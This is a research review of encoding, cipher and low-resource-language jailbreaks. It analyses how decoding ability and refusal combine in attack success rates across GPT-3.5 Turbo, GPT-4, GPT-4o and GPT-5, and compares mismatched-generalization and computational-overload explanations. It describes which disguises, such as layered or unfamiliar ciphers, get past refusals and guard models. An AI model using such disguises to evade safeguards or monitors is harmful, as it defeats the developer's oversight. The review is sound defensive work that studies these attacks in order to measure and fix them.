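# Cipher, encoding and low-resource-language jailbreaks, and how they depend on model capability

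## What these jailbreaks are and why a model must understand them first

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks use role play or persuasion, while others keep the meaning of the request and change only how it is written. The user can write the request in an encoding such as Base64, which uses a fixed public rule to turn text into letters, digits and symbols, or in a cipher, which replaces or reorders letters to hide the text. The user can also translate it into a low-resource language, meaning one with little text in the model's training data. A model that refuses the request in English will sometimes answer it in one of these forms.

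These jailbreaks work only if the model understands the rewritten text. A model that cannot read Base64 cannot give a harmful answer to a request written in it, so some of these failures appear only in models above a certain level of ability. It is an open question whether each gain in capability gives people more ways to make a model fail, or whether refusal spreads along with understanding, so that a model able to read a disguised request can also refuse it.

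### How a chat model comes to answer and to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. The first, pretraining, uses nearly all of the data. The developer collects text from across the internet and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In the process, the model learns grammar, facts and many skills that nobody set out to teach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months. The result is called a base model.

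A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Instruction training teaches it to do what a user asks by showing it example requests with good replies. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The two overlap because developers often mix safety examples into the instruction data. Many then add preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two replies to the same request. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, the researchers had a model answer each harmful request three times. When the answers included both a refusal and an unsafe reply, they trained the model to prefer the refusal.

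Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how small safety training data can be relative to pretraining data, because the institute released all of its training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Instruction training for the chat version used about 2.15 million prompts, of which about 110,000 (5%) came from three safety datasets. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per safety example, the safety data would be roughly one fifty-thousandth the size of the pretraining text. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* that no safety dataset can cover everything that pretraining covers. Researchers call the resulting failure mismatched generalization.

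This small amount of data seems to prevent many unsafe answers to harmful requests in plain English. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) put such requests to the smaller Olmo 3 model at each stage of its training. An automated judge rated 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe, compared with 3.0% after instruction training that included the safety examples and 3.9% after the final stage. Most of the instruction data is unrelated to safety, so the refusal examples may not account for the whole drop. Even in English, users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

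A refusal is a reply that declines to help. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, as when a programmer asks how to kill a stuck process and gets a warning about violence. Developers have to train against it deliberately. *How I Aligned Your Model* mixed in general instruction data because its safety data alone would have paired short requests almost entirely with refusals, which could easily teach a model to refuse short requests in general. WildJailbreak, one of the three safety datasets in Olmo 3, includes harmless prompts that resemble attacks, as *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes. Defenses against disguised text can also cause over-refusal. A model that refused all Base64 text would be immune to Base64 jailbreaks but couldn't help a programmer decode a configuration file.

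### One harmless sentence, six ways

| Form | The sentence | How a model could have learned to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | How are you? | From most of the web |
| Base64 | SG93IGFyZSB5b3U/ | From program code, emails and web pages |
| Cipher, each letter shifted 13 places | Ubj ner lbh? | From forums where people hide spoilers |
| Cipher, each letter shifted 1 place | Ipx bsf zpv? | From scattered examples, or by working through the rule |
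| Invented code, each vowel replaced by the next vowel | Huw eri yua? | Only from an explanation in the prompt |
| Scottish Gaelic | Ciamar a tha thu? | From the small Gaelic part of the web |

Base64 and the shift ciphers belong to the family of public encodings and known ciphers, which a model can learn from enough examples. Base64 turns every three characters of English into four characters from a fixed set of 64, so the encoded form of a message that begins with "How" always begins with SG93. In *Jailbroken*, an early analysis of why safety training fails, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) think large models probably pick up Base64 during pretraining and learn to directly follow instructions written in it.

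The 13-place shift, known as ROT13, shows how much exposure matters. A two-place shift is no more complicated, but *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that ROT13 is about 60 times more common in internet text. GPT-4, the strongest model in that study, decoded the ROT13 version of "Well, if they don't come, so be it" perfectly, but it decoded the two-place version as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." Even with ROT13, GPT-4 did better when the hidden sentence was a likely one, which suggests that it was partly guessing.

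How often a model saw an encoding in training can matter more than how many tokens the encoding takes. Morse code takes 6.9 times as many tokens as the plain message, and Bacon's cipher, which spells each letter as a group of five As and Bs, takes 7.9 times as many. Yet the models in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) handled Morse far better, and the researchers attribute the gap to how often dots and dashes appear in pretraining text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) makes a stronger claim, that models decrypt only the disguises that occur in their pretraining data. That is probably too strong for models that reason step by step before they answer. In the cryptanalysis tests, one such model, o4-mini, was much better than the larger GPT-4o at reading a reversed alphabet.

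A code invented and explained in the prompt requires a different ability, since the model cannot have seen it before. The model has to learn the rule and apply it while reading, rather than recall something from training. Older models did this very poorly. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), the prompt gave GPT-4 the rule for an alphabet shift and a worked example ("fgnl" stands for "stay"). GPT-4 scored zero on most of the 25 possible shifts. When the prompt had it decode one letter at a time, its average accuracy rose to 32%. GPT-4 had seen at least some of these shift ciphers in training, so a truly new code should be harder still.

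The remaining family uses human languages with little training data. These prompts may not be disguised at all, as when a Gaelic speaker writes in Gaelic. The model learns the language from whatever pages the web crawl picked up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models tend to perform worse in languages that are under-represented in training data. The decline is gradual, and there is no agreed threshold below which a language counts as low-resource.

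Researchers often classify a language as low-resource by how much of its text appears in a web crawl. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) uses a multilingual crawl called mC4 and places Swahili in the lower group with Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark that sorts 18 languages into four tiers, puts Swahili in the second-lowest tier and Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese in the lowest. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, so the label describes the training data and is a poor guide to how many people speak a language.

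### Refused, answered or not understood

When tested with any of these disguises, a model may refuse, give an on-topic answer to the original request, or give an unclear reply because it did not understand the text or responded to something else. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into these categories by hand because many were in code or contained errors. They did not grade the on-topic answers for accuracy. A model can also misread the text without seeming confused. GPT-4's line about cake, for example, is nearly fluent, and a model could go on to answer it.

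Unclear replies can make a weak model look safe. Wei and colleagues gave 32 harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. In plain English, it answered one and refused 31. In Base64, it also answered one but refused only two, and the other 29 replies were unclear. The share of harmful answers was 3% in both cases. It was low in English because the model refused, but in Base64 mostly because the model could not read the question.

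Benchmarks with only two categories don't separate refusals from nonsensical replies. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) assembled 440 unsafe requests for *SORRY-Bench* and rewrote them in 20 ways, including four encodings and ciphers and five translations. A reply counts as fulfilment if it gives substantial help with the request, and as refusal otherwise, even if it is nonsense. Mistral-7B, one of the least cautious models in the comparison, fulfilled 67% of the plain requests and 2% or fewer under each of the four encodings and ciphers. Because nonsense counts as refusal, these low scores don't show that encoding the requests made the model safer. Of the eight models tested this way, only GPT-4o became more compliant under any of the four, and Xie and colleagues suggest that its better understanding of complex instructions may be the reason.

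The same thing happens with languages. Mistral-7B's fulfilment rate fell by 28 to 58 percentage points when the requests were in Marathi, Tamil or Malayalam. Some models repeated a translated request back to the user, and these responses also counted as refusals.

Newer results also don't show whether a model refused an enciphered request or failed to decode it. Latif and colleagues tested a range of recent models with the SORRY-Bench ciphers. Claude Opus 4.8, a large commercial model from Anthropic, fulfilled 0.8% of the requests. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fulfilled 0.9%, though in its reasoning mode it had fulfilled 58.6% of the plain requests. It seems likely that Opus refused many of the enciphered requests and that Qwen failed to decode most of them.

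The scoring adds to the problem because software ran every reply through the cipher's decoder before the judge saw it. Even a harmful answer in plain English would have become noise and passed as safe. Latif and colleagues themselves warn that low fulfilment under a cipher does not establish refusal. One remedy is to send matched harmless requests through the same cipher and measure the difference between the two refusal rates, known as the harm gap. Earlier work had barely tried this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that Wei and colleagues used a single harmless prompt as their control.

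### Attack success rate and attack surface

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests tried that get a harmful answer. Requests the model could not read still count as attempts, which lowers the rate. This is why GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate on Base64 was 3%.

The attack surface is the range of input forms through which someone could make a model fail, regardless of how often each one works. Suppose one model reads only English and answers 20 of every 100 harmful requests. Another reads English, Base64 and Gaelic, and answers 2 of every 100 in each. The second model has a lower attack success rate but a wider attack surface, because it can fail in three input forms instead of one. A developer who tracked only the average rate would consider the second model an improvement.

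A request can take many forms, so an attacker can choose among them and try another when one fails. Wei and colleagues accounted for this by also counting an attack as successful if any of 28 methods, including encodings, worked on a request. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer in plain English and one in Base64, but by this measure it failed on all 32 requests.

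## The theory: abilities that spread further than safety training

Wei and colleagues attribute these failures to safety training being narrower than pretraining. In mismatched generalization, a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training does not cover, so it responds without regard to safety. They apply the idea to disguised text and also to requests for unusual output formats, such as JSON.

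Wei and colleagues argue that safety training probably contains nothing as unnatural as Base64, so a model that can read the encoding has not been trained to refuse requests written in it. They could not inspect the training of the commercial models they studied, and they describe their confirmation of the theory as indirect.

A model trained without any Base64 refusals might still refuse harmful Base64 requests, because models can refuse requests unlike any they saw in training. Whether it does depends largely on what it learned from its examples. If it learned to refuse harmful meanings, refusal should carry over to any form it can read, but if it learned to react to English words that often appear in harmful requests, refusal should disappear when those words do. Developers had reported that safety training carries over between human languages, but Wei and colleagues took the Base64 failures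 as a reason for caution about how far it generalizes.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, express the same idea with an inequality from domain adaptation, the study of how well a model trained on one kind of data performs on another:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + distance between the two + λ

The error is the attack success rate. The distance measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of input, and λ is error that training cannot remove. Training on more English refusals mainly reduces the error on training inputs. If a model represents a Base64 request much like the English original, the distance is small and refusal should carry over. The inequality gives only an upper bound on the error, so a large distance allows failure but does not guarantee it.

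Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model that fails on unfamiliar attacks lacks the knowledge to refuse them or has it but doesn't use it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, sampled up to 128 replies to each attack and scored the best one. Compared with a single reply, this cut attack success rates by an average of 60%, and the rate for a cipher-style attack fell below 10%. They conclude that the model had the knowledge but that training on short, direct refusals did not teach it to use that knowledge consistently. The test is generous, though, because a model that refuses only one time in 50 has a 92% chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries.

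A shortage of examples may not be the only reason that safety lags behind ability. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that safe behaviour in AI agents is inherently harder to extend to new tasks. They prove that, in many cases of a simple control problem, the function that maps each task to the best safe way of doing it has a higher Lipschitz constant than the function that maps each task to the best way overall. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. Similar tasks can therefore require very different safe behaviour, so practice on one teaches less about another. In their experiments, agents learned to copy safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to copy on new ones.

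This result may not apply to encoded requests. Rewriting a request in Base64 doesn't change its meaning or whether the model should refuse it, so once the model has worked out the meaning, the safety decision is the same as in English.

Wei and colleagues distinguish mismatched generalization from competing objectives, a failure in which a prompt makes the model's training goals conflict. Refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. This can happen in plain English, on topics that safety training covers thoroughly. Some jailbreaks exploit both failures, and their success rates do not measure how much each one contributed.

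### Why scale alone may not help

Wei and colleagues argue that making a model larger would not by itself solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers train a model to optimise. The training objective for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that GPT-4 built on, included terms that kept the model close to its earlier version and preserved its ability to predict ordinary text. Those terms can conflict with safety at any model size.

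Scale could make mismatched generalization worse. A larger model learns to read more kinds of input, but its refusals may not extend to all of them. For example, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64, while GPT-4 could, but with fewer safeguards. GPT-4 still could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, and Wei and colleagues guessed in 2023 that GPT-5 might.

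They also warn that the attack surface may grow combinatorially, since users can combine disguises. If a model can read five disguises, and a user can apply one or more of them to a request in a fixed order, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 disguised forms. If the model learns to read a sixth, the number rises to 63, so each new ability roughly doubles the count.

The usable attack surface would grow more slowly than this, because the model has to undo every layer correctly. If it succeeds 80% of the time on each layer, and errors are independent, it recovers a request with five layers only 33% of the time. The number of forms the model can read also matters less if refusal depends on meaning, because a developer would then have only one behaviour to teach.

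### The case for safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues conclude that defence may require safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A guard model, for example, is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones. If the main model can decode Base64 and the guard cannot, the guard will not recognise a harmful request or answer in that encoding. Human reviewers may also struggle with such text. Wei and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models become able to produce subtler outputs, such as messages hidden inside innocent-looking text.

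A guard with parity may still misjudge a request it can read, and some defences may not need parity. For example, an ordinary program can decode Base64 and pass the result to a small guard model. A guard could also block everything it cannot read, which takes no decoding ability but causes over-refusal. Codes that a user invents in the prompt are harder to decode with a program, because nobody can write the program in advance.

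Parity applies to the main model's training too. A model with perfect parity would refuse harmful requests in every form in which it could answer them. Checking for this requires measuring separately what the model understands and how it responds.

### Splitting the attack success rate in two

The decoding rate is the share of disguised requests that the model understands. Compliance given decoding is the share of understood harmful requests that it answers instead of refusing. Together they give the attack success rate:

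attack success rate = decoding rate × compliance given decoding

This assumes that a model never gives a harmful answer to a request it has not understood. That is nearly true when the whole request is in an unfamiliar cipher, but less so when the model can recognise a few words and guess the rest. Researchers therefore have to decide how much of a request the model must recover before the request counts as decoded.

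Take three invented models and give each of them 100 harmful requests in the same code.

| Model | Requests understood | Compliance given decoding | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: can barely read the code | 2 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| B: reads most of it and often complies | 80 | 50% | 40 | 40% |
| C: reads all of it and nearly always refuses | 100 | 2% | 2 | 2% |

If A, B and C are successive versions of one model, the attack success rate rises with capability and then falls. Between A and B, the decoding rate grows 40-fold while compliance stays the same. Between B and C, the decoding rate can grow by at most a quarter, while compliance falls by a factor of 25. The success rate rises as long as decoding grows by a larger factor than compliance shrinks. Once a model can decode nearly every prompt, the success rate can't change much unless compliance does.

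The formula does not require compliance to fall. A model that read all 100 requests and answered half of them would have a success rate of 50%, higher than B's. Whether real models progress from B to C depends on why B fails to refuse.

Behaviour like C's does occur. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. In a published example, the reasoning model o1 receives a request in ROT13, decodes it in its working notes, identifies it as disallowed by the policy and refuses. OpenAI chose to publish this single case, so it shows only that a model can read a disguised request and refuse it.

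Researchers have separated understanding from compliance before. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) recalculated success rates using only attacks that the model had understood, and the averages were slightly higher, at 28.7% for attacks in a single message and 36.1% for attacks spread over several. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) also found a rise when it counted only questions that models had deciphered correctly. Some rise is guaranteed, because dividing the success rate by a decoding rate below 100% gives a larger number. The size of the rise is more informative, since a small one means that models already understood most of the attacks that the study counted.

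The decoding rate can be hard to measure on harmful text because a model may refuse to transcribe it. Researchers can use harmless text instead, but the model may decode it at a different rate. Suppose model B decodes 80% of harmless sentences but only 60% of harmful ones, and its attack success rate is 40%. Dividing the attack success rate by the harmless decoding rate gives a compliance rate of 50%, but the true rate is 67%.

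### Computational overload

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) offers a different reason why a model might read a code and still fail to refuse. To converse in a difficult code, the model must translate, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all at the same time. The paper's computational-overload hypothesis is that translation uses so much of the model's limited computation that the safety judgment suffers. The model may then fail to refuse such requests even if it has learned to.

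This may happen because a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer does a limited amount of work. If many of the layers are needed to interpret the text, fewer remain to assess whether it is harmful. A model that writes out its reasoning first can spread the work over many more tokens.

Other researchers have made similar proposals for images. Song, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* that deciphering hard-to-read text in an image diverts the model's attention from the safety check. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) suggests that models working near the limit of their ability on problems with several images may devote too little capacity to safety.

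Experiments with harmless tasks give some evidence that a model's tasks can compete with each other. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count items while also solving a second problem. Gemini 3.7 Flash could not count as far with most of the second problems, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 28% of its counting range when the second problem involved a rule. Adding the same amount of text without a second problem affected neither model, so longer prompts do not explain the losses.

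This kind of competition does not always harm the same task. With some of the other problems, Claude Sonnet 5 kept its counting range, and its answers to the second problem got worse instead. Overload can cause jailbreaks only if it impairs the safety judgment while the model can still decode and answer well enough to produce a harmful reply, since the result would be nonsense if decoding failed first.

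### Telling the two explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions about compliance given decoding.

| Change | Mismatched generalization | Computational overload |
|---|---|---|
| A harder code, same model | Compliance depends on how far the code lies from the safety training data, and difficulty alone has no effect | Compliance rises with difficulty, even between equally unfamiliar codes |
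| A stronger model, same code | Compliance stays high unless refusal also generalises further | Compliance falls as decoding gets easier, and failures move to harder codes |
| Wider safety training | Compliance falls in the codes that the new training covers, and perhaps in similar ones | Compliance falls only if training makes decoding or judging harm less demanding |

The prediction for stronger models fits a suggestion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that complex jailbreaks compete with reasoning for capacity. Zhu and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax, the accuracy a model loses when it answers through a jailbreak instead of a plain question, is smaller in more capable models. If decoding uses so little of a strong model's capacity, the model should also have capacity left for the safety judgment. The study did not directly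 test whether jailbreaks and reasoning compete for capacity.

The overall attack success rate is a poor way to choose between the explanations. Song and colleagues found that success rises and then falls as text in an image becomes harder to read. They attribute this to overload, but mismatched generalization could produce the same curve. Slightly degraded text might already lie outside safety training, so the model would comply more often, and success would drop once the model could no longer read it.

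Their remedy also fits both explanations. The model went back to refusing when they had it transcribe the image, then assess its safety, and only then respond. Working in stages reduces the load at each stage, which would restore refusals if overload were the cause. But transcription also turns the request into plain text, the form that safety training covers best. The o1 example fits both explanations for the same reason.

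A cleaner experiment would vary a code's difficulty while holding its familiarity fixed. Researchers could invent an easy code and a hard one, make sure neither appears in any training data, and write the same requests in both. They could then compare compliance on the requests that the model decoded in both codes. Higher compliance in the hard code would be evidence that mismatched generalization isn't the whole explanation. It would be evidence against overload if the model read the easy code with little effort and still answered requests that it refuses in English. Researchers could estimate effort from the model's accuracy on harmless problems in each code.

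Researchers also need to measure familiarity separately, or mismatched generalization can explain almost any result. Wei and colleagues count prompts that contain many unrelated requests as an example of mismatched generalization, because safety training rarely includes such prompts. A supporter of overload would say that the extra requests use up capacity. With open training data, researchers could at least check how often safety training included a given kind of input.

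A developer could also test the two explanations by adding training examples in one code, including both refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. If the model then complied with fewer harmful requests in that code while decoding remained just as demanding, that would favour mismatched generalization. If compliance hardly changed, a lack of safety training in that code would be a poor explanation for the failure. Both explanations could be partly right. For example, a model might have learned only a weak tendency to refuse in an unfamiliar code, and the demands of decoding might then suppress it.

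The strongest evidence against mismatched generalization would be a model that, without safety training in any code, refused harmful requests in a newly invented code as reliably as in English. That would mean refusal spreads as far as understanding does. The model would also have to answer harmless requests in the new code, to rule out the blanket refusal that *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes.

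## Weaker and stronger models given the same encoded requests

In 2023, two groups of researchers each gave both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 the same encoded requests. OpenAI had announced both models that March. GPT-4, the stronger model, gave harmful answers more often in both studies. It may have understood more of the requests, refused fewer of those it understood, or both. Neither group calculated how much each effect contributed, but their published figures allow a rough estimate.

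### Base64

Half of Wei and colleagues' 32 harmful requests were the examples OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-4, and the rest came from Anthropic's safety tests. The test was demanding because the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave only three clear replies to the Base64 requests: one harmful answer and two refusals. GPT-4 answered 11 requests, refused 21 and gave no unclear replies. If an unclear reply means that the model did not understand the request, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 33% of the requests it decoded and GPT-4 with 34%. On this estimate, the attack succeeded 11 times as often on GPT-4 almost entirely because GPT-4 could read the requests.

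The models clearly differ in their ability to decode the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a harmless Base64 prompt, so its unclear replies came from a lack of understanding rather than caution. The evidence that the models comply at similar rates once they decode a request is much weaker, because GPT-3.5 Turbo decoded only three requests and the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

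Another version of the test shows how unstable that figure is. Wei and colleagues sent the same requests in Base64 with different instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered none, refused 17 and gave 15 unclear replies, while GPT-4 answered three and refused 28. The weaker model appeared safer here, but the gap is small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have refused some requests because the encoded text looked suspicious, even though it could not read it.

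GPT-4's own results are better evidence for mismatched generalization. When the 32 requests were in plain English, it answered one and refused 30. It understood nearly all the requests in both English and Base64, but its compliance rose from 3% in English to 34% in Base64. The encoding does not account for the whole rise, since GPT-4 complied with only 10% and 16% of the requests it understood in two versions with different instructions. Those rates are still several times its rate in English.

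GPT-4, the more capable model, was harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 Turbo with some plain-English prompts that both models could read. One role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% with GPT-4, and another worked on 97% and 50%, respectively. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

### ASCII codes

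*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models on a larger set of requests, 199 in each of 11 domains. One of its encodings was ASCII, which assigns a number to each English character, so "Hi" becomes 72 105. For each encoding or cipher, human annotators checked 50 replies from the crime domain and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. With ASCII, 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were valid, compared with 100% of GPT-4's.

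GPT-4 also judged whether replies were unsafe. In the crime domain, where its verdicts matched human ones about 96% of the time, it rated 37.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASCII replies unsafe, compared with 68.3% of GPT-4's. The second half of this table is based on treating a valid reply as a sign that the model understood the request.

| Study and encoding | Model | Decoding rate | Attack success rate | Compliance given decoding (own calculation) |
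|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 3% | 33% |
| Wei and colleagues, Base64 | GPT-4 | 100% | 34% | 34% |
| Yuan and colleagues, ASCII, crime domain | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 37% | 78% |
| Yuan and colleagues, ASCII, crime domain | GPT-4 | 100% | 68% | 68% |

In the ASCII test, the decoding rate roughly doubled from the weaker model to the stronger one and compliance fell slightly, though the fall may not be real. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 24 valid replies out of 50, so its true decoding rate could plausibly be between 34% and 63%, which would put its compliance between about 60% and 100%. The crime figures do show that GPT-4's better decoding is enough to explain its higher attack success rate, without assuming that it refused less readily.

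That conclusion may not hold outside the crime domain. Averaged over all 11 domains, the attack success rates for ASCII were 23.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for GPT-4. If GPT-3.5 Turbo understood requests in every domain as well as it understood the crime requests, its compliance would be about 49%, well below GPT-4's 72%. In that case, GPT-4's weaker refusal would explain part of the gap. But the annotators checked validity only for crime, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may instead have understood fewer requests in the other domains.

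One of the Chinese encodings was an exception in the crime domain, where GPT-4 gave fewer unsafe replies than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Unsafe replies fell from 26.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10.7% with GPT-4, while valid replies rose from 72% to 98%, so compliance given decoding fell from about 37% to 11%. Across all 11 domains, however, GPT-4 gave more unsafe replies to this encoding than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, at 45.2% compared with 17.4%.

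### What else could explain the difference

In each prompt, Yuan and colleagues included three example exchanges with unsafe answers, written in the same code as the request. These examples helped teach the model the code, but they also showed the model complying with harmful requests. The high ASCII rates therefore measure the combined effect of the encoding and the examples.

The researchers then replaced the unsafe examples with harmless ones. GPT-4's unsafe rate for ASCII fell from 68.3% to 2.0%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell only to 22.6%, so the stronger model became the safer one. This may be because GPT-4 was better at picking up what the examples had in common, whether that was compliance or harmless conversation. Either way, GPT-4 could evidently refuse in ASCII when nothing in the prompt encouraged it to comply.

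The unsafe examples also do not fully explain the unsafe replies. With unsafe examples in plain English and no code, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies only 1.0% of the time. In two other codes, it gave them 26% and 40% of the time even with harmless examples. Its refusals seem to have carried over to some codes much better than to others, which fits mismatched generalization but does not explain why ASCII was easier to protect.

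Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo also cannot separate the effect of ability from that of safety training, because the models differed in both. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the ASCII requests in the crime domain, nearly as many as GPT-4, and none were unsafe. Both models could read the code, so something other than reading ability must explain the large difference in how safe their answers were. Safety training is the obvious candidate, although Anthropic and OpenAI may also have trained their models on different amounts of encoded text.

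### Unfamiliar and layered ciphers

Yuan and colleagues made up a cipher by assigning the letters of the alphabet at random, and even GPT-4 could not use it after more than ten examples. They concluded that such ciphers do not work as jailbreaks if they never occur in pretraining data.

Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, challenged this conclusion. They first measured how well five models decoded 240 harmless sentences in ten ciphers. The models recovered 36% of the sentences in common ciphers, 22% in uncommon ones and 22% in ciphers the researchers had designed.

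One of the invented ciphers replaces whole words and includes the list of replacements in the prompt, so the model can look words up without working letter by letter. Another gives each letter a position on a grid, much like the Polybius square, a classical cipher that could have appeared in models' training data, so it may not be entirely new to them. Yuan and colleagues later suggested that models rely on pretraining to read letter-level ciphers but can learn word-level rules from a prompt. That would reconcile most of the two groups' results.

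The models also relied heavily on guessing. When Handa and colleagues replaced the characters in the harmless sentences with random ones, the decoding rate fell by 79% on average. A model that had fully learned the rule would have decoded random text about as well as English.

For the jailbreak tests, the researchers used 50 harmful requests and added a sentence to each prompt encouraging the model to comply. They measured decoding and harmful answers separately, using GPT-4o mini to judge harm. They also tested ciphers applied on top of one another. The latest version of the study includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open model from OpenAI. Both reason before they answer, unlike GPT-4o.

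| Model | Base64: decoded / harmful answers | Five uncommon or invented ciphers | Layered ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% / 10% | 6–98% / 16–40% | 0–92% / 8–78% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% / 36% | 44–100% / 16–60% | 54–86% / 38–72% |
| GPT-5 | 66% / 0% | 38–76% / 0% | 72–82% / 0–8% |

GPT-4o's results fit the idea that refusal weakens as a code becomes less familiar. It decoded two of the less familiar ciphers almost as well as Base64, at 94% and 98%, but gave harmful answers to 40% of the requests in each. Its compliance given decoding was therefore just over 40%, compared with 10% for Base64. Handa and colleagues think developers have probably added common encodings to their safety training. Computational overload could also produce this pattern if the less familiar ciphers took GPT-4o more effort to read.

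Handa and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable to complex ciphers as they get better at decoding. The comparison between GPT-4o and the weaker models supports this. Layering ciphers raised the highest success rate on GPT-4o from 40% to 78%, but did little to raise success rates on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which could decode almost none of the layered requests.

GPT-5 does not fit that conclusion well. It decoded most of the layered requests, but its highest attack success rate was 8%, or four requests out of 50. The researchers emphasise that layering raised the rate from zero, and this did widen the attack surface. But GPT-5 was still much safer than the less capable GPT-4o, which answered a far larger share of the requests it could read. GPT-5 was not simply refusing everything in a cipher, because it responded correctly when the researchers rewrote the requests to be harmless.

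Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5's low rates. The smaller gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, and it decoded many of the ciphers about as well, yet its measured rates were much higher. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since the judge often marked a reply as unsafe for harmful content in the model's visible reasoning. The rest could reflect differences in safety training, general ability or both.

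Some models gave harmful answers to more requests than they had decoded. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, decoded none of the ROT13 requests, but the judge marked 28% of its replies as unsafe. Handa and colleagues found that models often recovered enough words to guess the meaning of a request. Dividing the attack success rate by such a strict decoding rate can therefore give a compliance rate above 100%, which limits what anyone can calculate from the data.

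Second, compliance depends strongly on which requests are used. With another set of harmful requests, GPT-4o's attack success rate for Base64 rose from 10% to 51%, although its decoding rate hardly changed. A difference that large is a good reason not to compare models too precisely across studies, and GPT-5's zeros, which come from the first set, might not hold for every kind of request.

### Were later models able to read what GPT-4 could not?

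Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, and testing GPT-5 checks this directly. In their 2023 study, GPT-4 answered five of the 32 ROT13 requests, refused seven and gave 20 unclear replies. The later figures in this table come from Handa and colleagues.

| Model | ROT13 requests decoded | Attack success rate | Compliance given decoding (own calculation) |
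|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 38% | 16% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 0% | 0% |

The guess that models would learn to read encoded requests was right, and GPT-4o could already do so in 2024. The worry that safeguards would not keep up was right for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. The attack success rate rose as models got better at decoding, then fell once compliance dropped enough to outweigh that improvement. The two studies used different requests and prompts, so their exact figures are not comparable. GPT-5 gave no harmful answers to the 40 requests it decoded, but with so few requests, its true compliance rate could still be several percent.

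GPT-5 decoded fewer ROT13 requests than GPT-4o. This is odd, because newer and larger models generally decode more in tests on harmless text. GPT-5 may have refused some of the requests without writing out the decoded text.

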